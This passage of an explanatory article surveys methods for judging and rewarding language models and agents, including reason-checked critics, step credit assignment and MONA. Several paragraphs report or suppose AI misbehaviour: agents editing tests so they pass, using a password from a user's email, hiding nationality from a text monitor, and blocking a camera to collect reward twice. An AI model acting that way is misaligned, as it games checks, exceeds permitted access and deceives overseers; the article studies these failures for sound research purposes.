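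Their training method, R-Align, pays a critic 1 if its verdict is right and its reasons contain the decisive point from a reference explanation, and 0 otherwise. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, either by merging people's comments or by justifying a known label. These are the results for 14-billion-parameter judges, with the last column showing the average over eight benchmarks for a model that learned from each judge and started at 53.9:

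| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | Score of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

With 8-billion-parameter judges, the trained models scored 58.1, 57.6 and 59.7. The gain over verdict-only judges was about 2 points at both sizes. It came mostly from general conversation with the larger judges, and more from mathematics and programming with the smaller ones. On one test of instruction following, the score of the model trained with the smaller R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

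Lai and colleagues also report that the share of comparisons with both a right verdict and right reasons predicts how well the trained model will do. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. Most of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the six judges in their main comparison, which excludes RRM-32B, the published scores give correlations of 0.90 and 0.81. Checking reasons seems most useful for catching an occasional bad judge with high verdict accuracy, and less useful for choosing between ordinary ones.

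### Checking reasons without a reference

The training methods so far all compare a critic's reasons with points drawn or learned from someone else's explanations. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, ask whether the reasons justify the verdict. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision, makes three checks with the help of language models:

- **Soundness:** the evidence is real and each inference follows from it.
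- **Coverage:** the reasons address the important issues, which a separate model lists without seeing the critique.
- **Decision support:** the verified reasons favour the chosen response.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the three checks, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

Decision support separates an admitted weakness from a contradiction. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$ and a comparison between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). The verified reasons narrow this comparison to a range with midpoint $c_k$, which extends by $h_k$ on either side. With $v = 1$ for a verdict of A and $v = -1$ for B, the support for the verdict is at least

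$$\sum_k \omega_k\,(v\,c_k - h_k)$$

For code and science, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a critique shows that A is more correct, B is clearer and the two tie on instructions, but doesn't discuss completeness. For a verdict of A, the discussed criteria add up to $0.40 - 0.15 = 0.25$. Completeness could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so in the worst case it subtracts 0.20 and leaves 0.05. The reasons therefore support A even if B is more complete. For a verdict of B, the same calculation gives $-0.25 - 0.20 = -0.45$.

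To test the checks, Sun and colleagues damaged 2,000 critiques in different ways and counted how often each score fell noticeably:

| Damage | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | 90.5% | 24.0% | 19.5% | 89.5% |
| Key issues removed | 30.4% | 64.1% | 47.8% | 67.4% |
| Verdict reversed, reasons unchanged | 1.0% | 7.0% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

Contrary reasons are therefore fairly easy to catch automatically, but missing reasons are not. Adding a true advantage of the losing response also lowered the combined score for 16.5% of critiques, and adding irrelevant facts lowered it for 20.5%.

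Sun and colleagues trained critics with DPO on pairs of critiques, including about 3,000 pairs in which both verdicts were right but one critique had better reasons. The share of reasons that didn't support their conclusion fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. On RM-Bench, a Llama critic trained this way reached 67.0% accuracy, compared with 63.3% after verdict-only training on the same data, and a Qwen critic reached 76.2%, compared with 73.5%. They didn't use these critics to train another model, so it is unknown how the critics would affect that training.

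### Good reasons that nobody listed

If a critic notices a real error that the annotators overlooked, the measure of consistency with human reasons counts it as a miss. Under the multiplied reward, a right verdict based entirely on such errors receives zero reward, the same as a wrong verdict. The best models score at most about 0.4, which may therefore reflect gaps in the annotators' lists as well as poor reasoning.

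Lai and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small in practice, because strong models rarely miss the decisive point. By their measure, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode gave the wrong reasons for 11.7% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Asking only for the decisive point is more lenient than asking for a full list. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it also wrote the references and judged the matches, so the measure may partly reward reasoning like its own.

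Decision Certificate Supervision does not rely on people to list the important issues, but it has a similar weakness. GPT-4o mini, which lists them instead, found only 29% of the issues that people had recorded. A critic can therefore score well on coverage while overlooking much of what people noticed.

### Reasons made up afterwards

People's stated reasons may not be what led to their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist.

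Wu tested whether this also happens when people judge chatbot responses. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses. On some trials, they then saw the rejected response presented as their choice and had to explain why they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. One participant praised a swapped response for its "specific and accurate information", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

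This makes people's stated reasons less reliable as a record of how they decide, but a reason made up afterwards can still be true and important, which matters more for training a critic than whether the reason caused the choice. However, people may defend whichever response they think they chose, much as the halo effect shifts their scores for individual qualities. Developers could reduce this risk by having annotators list faults before they choose, or by having someone else check the reasons against the responses.

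A model's written reasons may also not be what produced its verdict. Sun and colleagues edited responses to change an important fault, then checked whether the critique changed with it. Their Llama critic updated its assessment 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5% before training. This shows that the critique depends on the evidence in the response, but it leaves open whether the verdict depends on the critique.

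### Invented and inflated faults

A critic can also support its verdict with faults that don't exist. OpenAI found this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, but that the models also invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones than the critic did. OpenAI announced plans in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) to give similar help to the people who label its training data.

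Newer critics still invent flaws. *PRISM* (2026), a test of automatic peer reviewers for research papers, found that one system invented about 3.6% of the flaws it raised and another invented 16.2%. The true rates are probably higher, because the checker was reluctant to reject a flaw. The first system also found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviews found 31%, so a critic can be thorough without inventing many flaws.

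Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that five language models often rejected correct programs. Asking the models to explain their verdict and propose a fix made this error more common. Over-critical step judges make the same mistake, but it is a particular problem for a generative reward model, which has to write objections before every verdict.

A reward for reasons can encourage or discourage invented faults, depending on how it is scored. In the Qwen team's formula, adding a reason at the end of the list never lowers the score, because $P_k$ counts only where a reason matches. The extra reason might match a human point by luck, so a critic can raise its score by adding doubtful objections. The test allows only five reasons, but training had no such limit. The soundness check in Decision Certificate Supervision penalizes invented faults, since one unsupported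 claim lowers the score for its whole criterion.

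## In long agent tasks, should each step or the result decide?

An agent is a model that carries out a task by acting on something outside itself, such as a website or a set of files, and reading what comes back. Unlike someone solving a mathematics problem, an agent can be locked out of a website it needs. Suppose an agent has to buy a pair of shoes. It finds the right pair in the right size but can't buy them because the site requires a login and it has no password. Every step was sound, but the purchase failed. Another agent might buy the right shoes by signing in with a password it found in the user's email, which the user would never have approved.

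Long tasks also make a single verdict less informative. If an attempt takes 50 actions and fails, GRPO discourages all 50 equally, even if 49 of them were right.

### Scoring the work and the result separately

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge for web tasks that reports two verdicts and never merges them. A language model first writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the attempt, and then checks each criterion against the agent's actions and screenshots. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

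$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that turned out to apply. For example, if the task is to report the price of a window seat and the flight doesn't exist, the price criterion is excluded from both sums. The second verdict, the outcome label, is yes if a reasonable user would consider the task done and no otherwise.

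An agent loses points for an early mistake only once. One agent had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for reporting the net worth of the person it chose. By contrast, the rubric method GEAR cuts the credit for a criterion when its conditions fail.

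By design, the two verdicts differ in only one kind of case, when something outside the agent's control blocks the task:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A login page, CAPTCHA or sold-out item stopped the agent, which reported it | Success | Failure |
| The agent got around the block and delivered the right result | Success | Success |
| The agent chose the wrong product or date | Loses points | Failure, if it affects the goal |
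| The agent also put something in the cart that nobody had asked for | Loses points | Failure |

On three sets of web tasks, two agents had process success rates 8.4 to 23.6 percentage points above their outcome success rates. The widest gap was for an agent using GPT-5, with 63.5% process success and 39.9% outcome success. Blocks may not explain the whole gap, because an attempt needs only 80% of the points to count as a process success. One annotator described an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 within certain limits. It set every filter correctly but picked a car that wasn't the cheapest. A rubric that gives at least 80% of its points to the filters would pass that attempt, so the total would hide a fatal error.

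Rosset and colleagues compared both verdicts with human labels. Agreement is on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| | 140 attempts, in-house experts | 106 attempts, outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Process | 0.59 | 0.43 |

They conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For outcomes, this depends on when the outside annotators gave their labels. The 0.58 comes from labels they gave after seeing the judge's verdict and reasoning. With their earlier, independent labels, agreement with the judge was only 0.39, while two annotators working independently agreed at 0.57. Some of the changes were real corrections, as with the Porsche. Of the 34 outcome labels that changed, 31 went from success to failure, mostly because the judge had pointed out something the annotator missed. But people may also defer to a confident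 explanation, and the experiment can't separate genuine corrections from deference.

The judge accepted 1% of the failed attempts in the first set and 8% in the second, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. WebVoyager's judge, which is older, accepted 45% of the failures in the first set and 60% in the second.

How much a block distorts training on outcomes depends on how often it happens. If a site stops all eight attempts in a GRPO group, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If it stops four at random, training discourages the sound steps in those four. Rewarding the process score would avoid this, but it could also teach an agent to report blocks too readily, since reporting a real block can earn full marks. The rubric counts giving up after one failed attempt as the agent's fault, but the experiments only measured agreement with labels, so it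 is unknown whether this rule would prevent the problem in training.

### Estimating a step's credit from many attempts

A developer who trusts the outcome can still try to work out which steps produced it. GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, and these attempts often pass through the same situations. Three recent methods use these shared situations to assign credit to each step without step labels or a PRM.

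*SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ordinary GRPO advantages. It treats steps from different attempts as the same if they share the same recent history, action and result, and it gives them the average of their advantages. Steps that occur in only one attempt keep their original advantage. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four attempts begin with the same search, that search gets 0. A click that appears in both successes and one failure gets $(1+1-1)/3 = 0.33$. A click that appears in only one failure still gets −1, even if it was a good idea.

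On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, SALT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 81.8% to 85.2%. But with four attempts per task instead of eight, GRPO did slightly better without SALT. A larger model trained with a different algorithm, RLOO, also got slightly worse at online shopping tasks with SALT, falling from 76.8% to 75.2%.

An earlier method, GiGPO, compares what happened after each visit to the same situation. A step gets positive local credit if its final reward, discounted by how many steps away it was, is higher than in the other attempts from that situation. GiGPO then adds this local credit to the GRPO advantage.

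The local credit can be badly wrong. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must put a cooled pot on a stove. In four attempts from one group, the agent cleans the pot at the sink, which does nothing to cool it. One attempt still succeeds because of what the agent does later, and the other three fail. GiGPO gives the cleaning a credit of 4.13 in the successful attempt and −0.74 in each failed one. If the four count equally, the average is +0.48, so training makes a useless action more likely.

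A correct step can also get negative credit. In a shopping task, two successful attempts make the same correct click on a flavour. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes back through the search results and takes 23. GiGPO credits the click with 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one, although the click had nothing to do with the extra steps.

AdaStep keeps the GRPO advantage $A_E$ but multiplies the local credit $A_S$ by a weight for each situation $s$:

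$$A = A_E + w(s)\,A_S \qquad\qquad w(s) = \frac{\text{variance between actions}}{\text{total variance of the returns}}$$

The numerator measures how much the average return differs between actions. Suppose an agent tries each of two actions equally often in some situation. If one always leads to success and the other never does, the choice of action explains all of the variance in return and the weight is 1. If both lead to success half of the time, the choice explains none of the variance and the weight is 0. If one leads to success three times in four and the other once in four, the variance between actions is 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.25, so the weight is 0.25.

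For the pot, the credits become 0.86 and −0.56. Cleaning it still gets positive credit in the successful attempt, but the average over the four attempts is now −0.21. For the flavour, the credits become 1.07 and 0.35, both positive.

AdaStep can calculate the weight only when a situation has at least two different actions with at least two returns each. Many situations don't, and in those AdaStep uses the full local credit, even though that credit is probably least reliable there. On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model still succeeded more often with this rule (97.6%) than when local credit was ignored in those cases (92.2%). In the main experiments, which covered three models and three sets of tasks, AdaStep improved on GiGPO every time, by about 0.5 to 9.4 points.

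Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, join all the attempts at a task into one graph. Each situation is a node and each action is an arrow to the next situation. Every end point gets the final reward, 1 or 0, and the method works backwards to give each node a value $V$, which is the average discounted value of the nodes that followed it. A step's basic credit is the change in value:

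$$A_t = \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose attempts from situation D succeed three times in four, attempts from situation L succeed once in four, and the situation before them has a value of 0.5. With no discounting, moving to D scores +0.25 and moving to L scores −0.25. An attempt that moves to D and later fails still gets +0.25 for that move, because most attempts from D succeed.

This is the potential-based bonus from the discussion of step rewards, except that the end points keep their rewards. Without discounting, the credits in an attempt add up to its final reward minus the value of the starting point, so the method divides the outcome among the steps without changing the total. The full method also mixes in credit from later steps and rescales the result for each node.

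These are success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| SALT | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| Trajectory graph | 97.4% | 82.3% |

The ranking is approximate because Yao and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers with different set-ups. In SALT's own experiments, plain GRPO reached 81.8% and 72.2%, so SALT's real gain on these tasks was about 3 points. On questions that require web searches, the trajectory graph beat GiGPO by only 1.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model.

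All of these methods need situations that recur. A simulated kitchen has a limited number of states, and a program can match them exactly. Two attempts at writing a market report may never pass through the same state, so the methods need a rule for which situations are similar enough to count as the same.

They also assume that the outcome reward is correct. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and its reward is 1 if the tests pass. In some attempts, it edits the tests so that anything passes. After that edit, the agent nearly always gets the reward, so the value of that state is close to 1. The edit may then get more credit than any other step, and better credit assignment would make the agent learn to cheat faster.

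### The case for letting approval of steps decide

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) that developers should supervise how a system works and avoid training it on outcomes. Ought was then building AI tools for research. Stuhlmüller and Byun favour systems in which people can understand how a task breaks down into smaller ones, and each component learns from demonstrations of its own small task or from feedback on it.

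Their first argument is that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can wait 30 years to reward a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. People already trust some work without seeing outcomes from similar cases. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan.

The second argument is about safety. A measure of results can't fully separate good results from those that only seem good. As systems become more capable, they get better at finding ways to raise the measure, including tampering with sensors or corrupting the institutions that do the measuring. A system has less incentive to do this if each component learns only to perform a role that people understand.

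Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training on results will almost always do better on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems outperformed those with hand-designed parts. Their proposal also depends on breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own, which may not be possible for every task.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a version of this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later:

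$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA removes the second term and replaces it with an overseer's approval:

$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

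The first MONA experiment used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that had to write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. Correct tests earned a reward, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose correct tests earn 1 point, code that passes them earns another, and the agent's code passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, thorough tests lead to 1.6 points on average and trivial ones to 2, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, the code's points don't count toward the reward for the tests. Both kinds of test then earn 1 point, so even slight approval for thoroughness leads the agent to write thorough ones.

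That is roughly what happened over ten runs of each method. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. An applicant's nationality affected how the loan performed, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide the nationality in the text in a form the monitor missed and then use it in the decision. The third experiment used a simple grid, monitored by a camera, in which an agent earned a reward for delivering a block. The ordinary agent obstructed the camera and collected the reward twice, while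 the MONA agent delivered one block.

Rewarding each step does not by itself give this protection. The ordinary agents were also rewarded for individual steps, but training added later rewards to each step's own, so an early step could gain reward by corrupting a later judgment. In a further experiment, Farquhar and colleagues showed that the problem returns when approval is based on what happened after the step. Monte Carlo step labels and the credits from SALT, AdaStep and the trajectory graph therefore cannot serve as approval, since all of them come from later results.

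MONA limits performance because it keeps an agent from learning any strategy the overseer can't follow, whether harmful or excellent. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer judging by foresight would have marked it down. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought the risks from those systems were limited. They meant it for future systems that find strategies people can't evaluate.

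Under MONA, the agent no longer gains by setting up a trick for later, but it still gains by making the current step look good to the overseer. The method therefore doesn't prevent a chatbot from flattering its users, since each flattering reply is rewarded immediately.

### The case for letting results decide

Move 37 shows a drawback of MONA, but it also supports judging by results. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so nobody needed to understand the move. When a check on the result is as hard to fool as the rules of Go, the main effect of requiring approval for each step is to rule out good strategies.

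People also find steps harder to judge than results. In the study of web tasks, agreement between two independent annotators was 0.57 on whether an attempt had succeeded and 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well. One annotator admitted that they at first gave too much credit to work that looked methodical but failed at the end. A model trained on approval can learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable but isn't sound.

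The choice therefore depends on which judgment is easier to fool in the task at hand. A delivered parcel is hard to fake, which favors judging the result. A developer has little choice but to judge the reasoning in a business plan if its results will take ten years to arrive. When the agent can edit the test suite, the developer has a reason to look at the steps even though the result is available immediately.

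### When later work repairs early mistakes

*Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) studies a related problem in economics. An analyst writes a first report that is either right or wrong, and effort makes it more likely to be right. A chain of reviewers then revises it. The employer can't see the analyst's effort and must choose between two bonuses. "Outcome evaluation" pays if the final report is right, and "process evaluation" pays if the first and final reports agree.

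Let $S$ be the chance that a right first report leads to a right final one, and $R$ the chance that the reviewers repair a wrong first report. If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by $\Delta$, it raises the chance of each bonus by

$$\text{outcome: } \Delta(S - R) \qquad\qquad \text{agreement: } \Delta(S + R - 1)$$

As long as both are positive, agreement gives the stronger incentive when $R$ is above one half. If reviewers repair most mistakes, the final report is usually right whatever the analyst did, so a correct final report is poor evidence of effort. But agreement is then good evidence, because reviewers would probably have changed a wrong first report.

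In Ye's worked example, effort raises the first report's accuracy from 55% to 65%. The last two columns give the increase in the chance of a bonus, in percentage points:

| Reviewers | Wrong reports repaired | Outcome bonus | Agreement bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 45% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 53% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.7 | 4.5 |

Outcome evaluation is stronger for short chains of reviewers and process evaluation for long ones, with the switch at the third reviewer. This pattern requires that each reviewer see only the previous report and one new piece of evidence of limited strength, and that the first report be weak enough for that evidence to overturn it. If the first report is so reliable that reviewers copy it, they correct no errors. Outcome evaluation then keeps its full strength at any chain length, and the reviewers' agreement is uninformative because it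 is automatic.

The model describes organizations, where a long chain has many reviewers rather than many actions, but its account of repair still applies to agents. The cleaned pot earned credit because later steps saved the attempt. The more often an agent recovers from its mistakes, the less we can infer about any early step from a good result.

The agreement bonus carries over less well to AI agents. Ye's reviewers want the final report to be true and gain nothing from the analyst's bonus, but a single agent rewarded for agreement could collect the reward by never revising its first answer. The employer's problem is also less common in AI, since developers usually keep a full record of what an agent did. In Ye's model, an employer who can see both the first report and the truth does best by paying directly for a correct first report, and the later reviews add nothing to that incentive.
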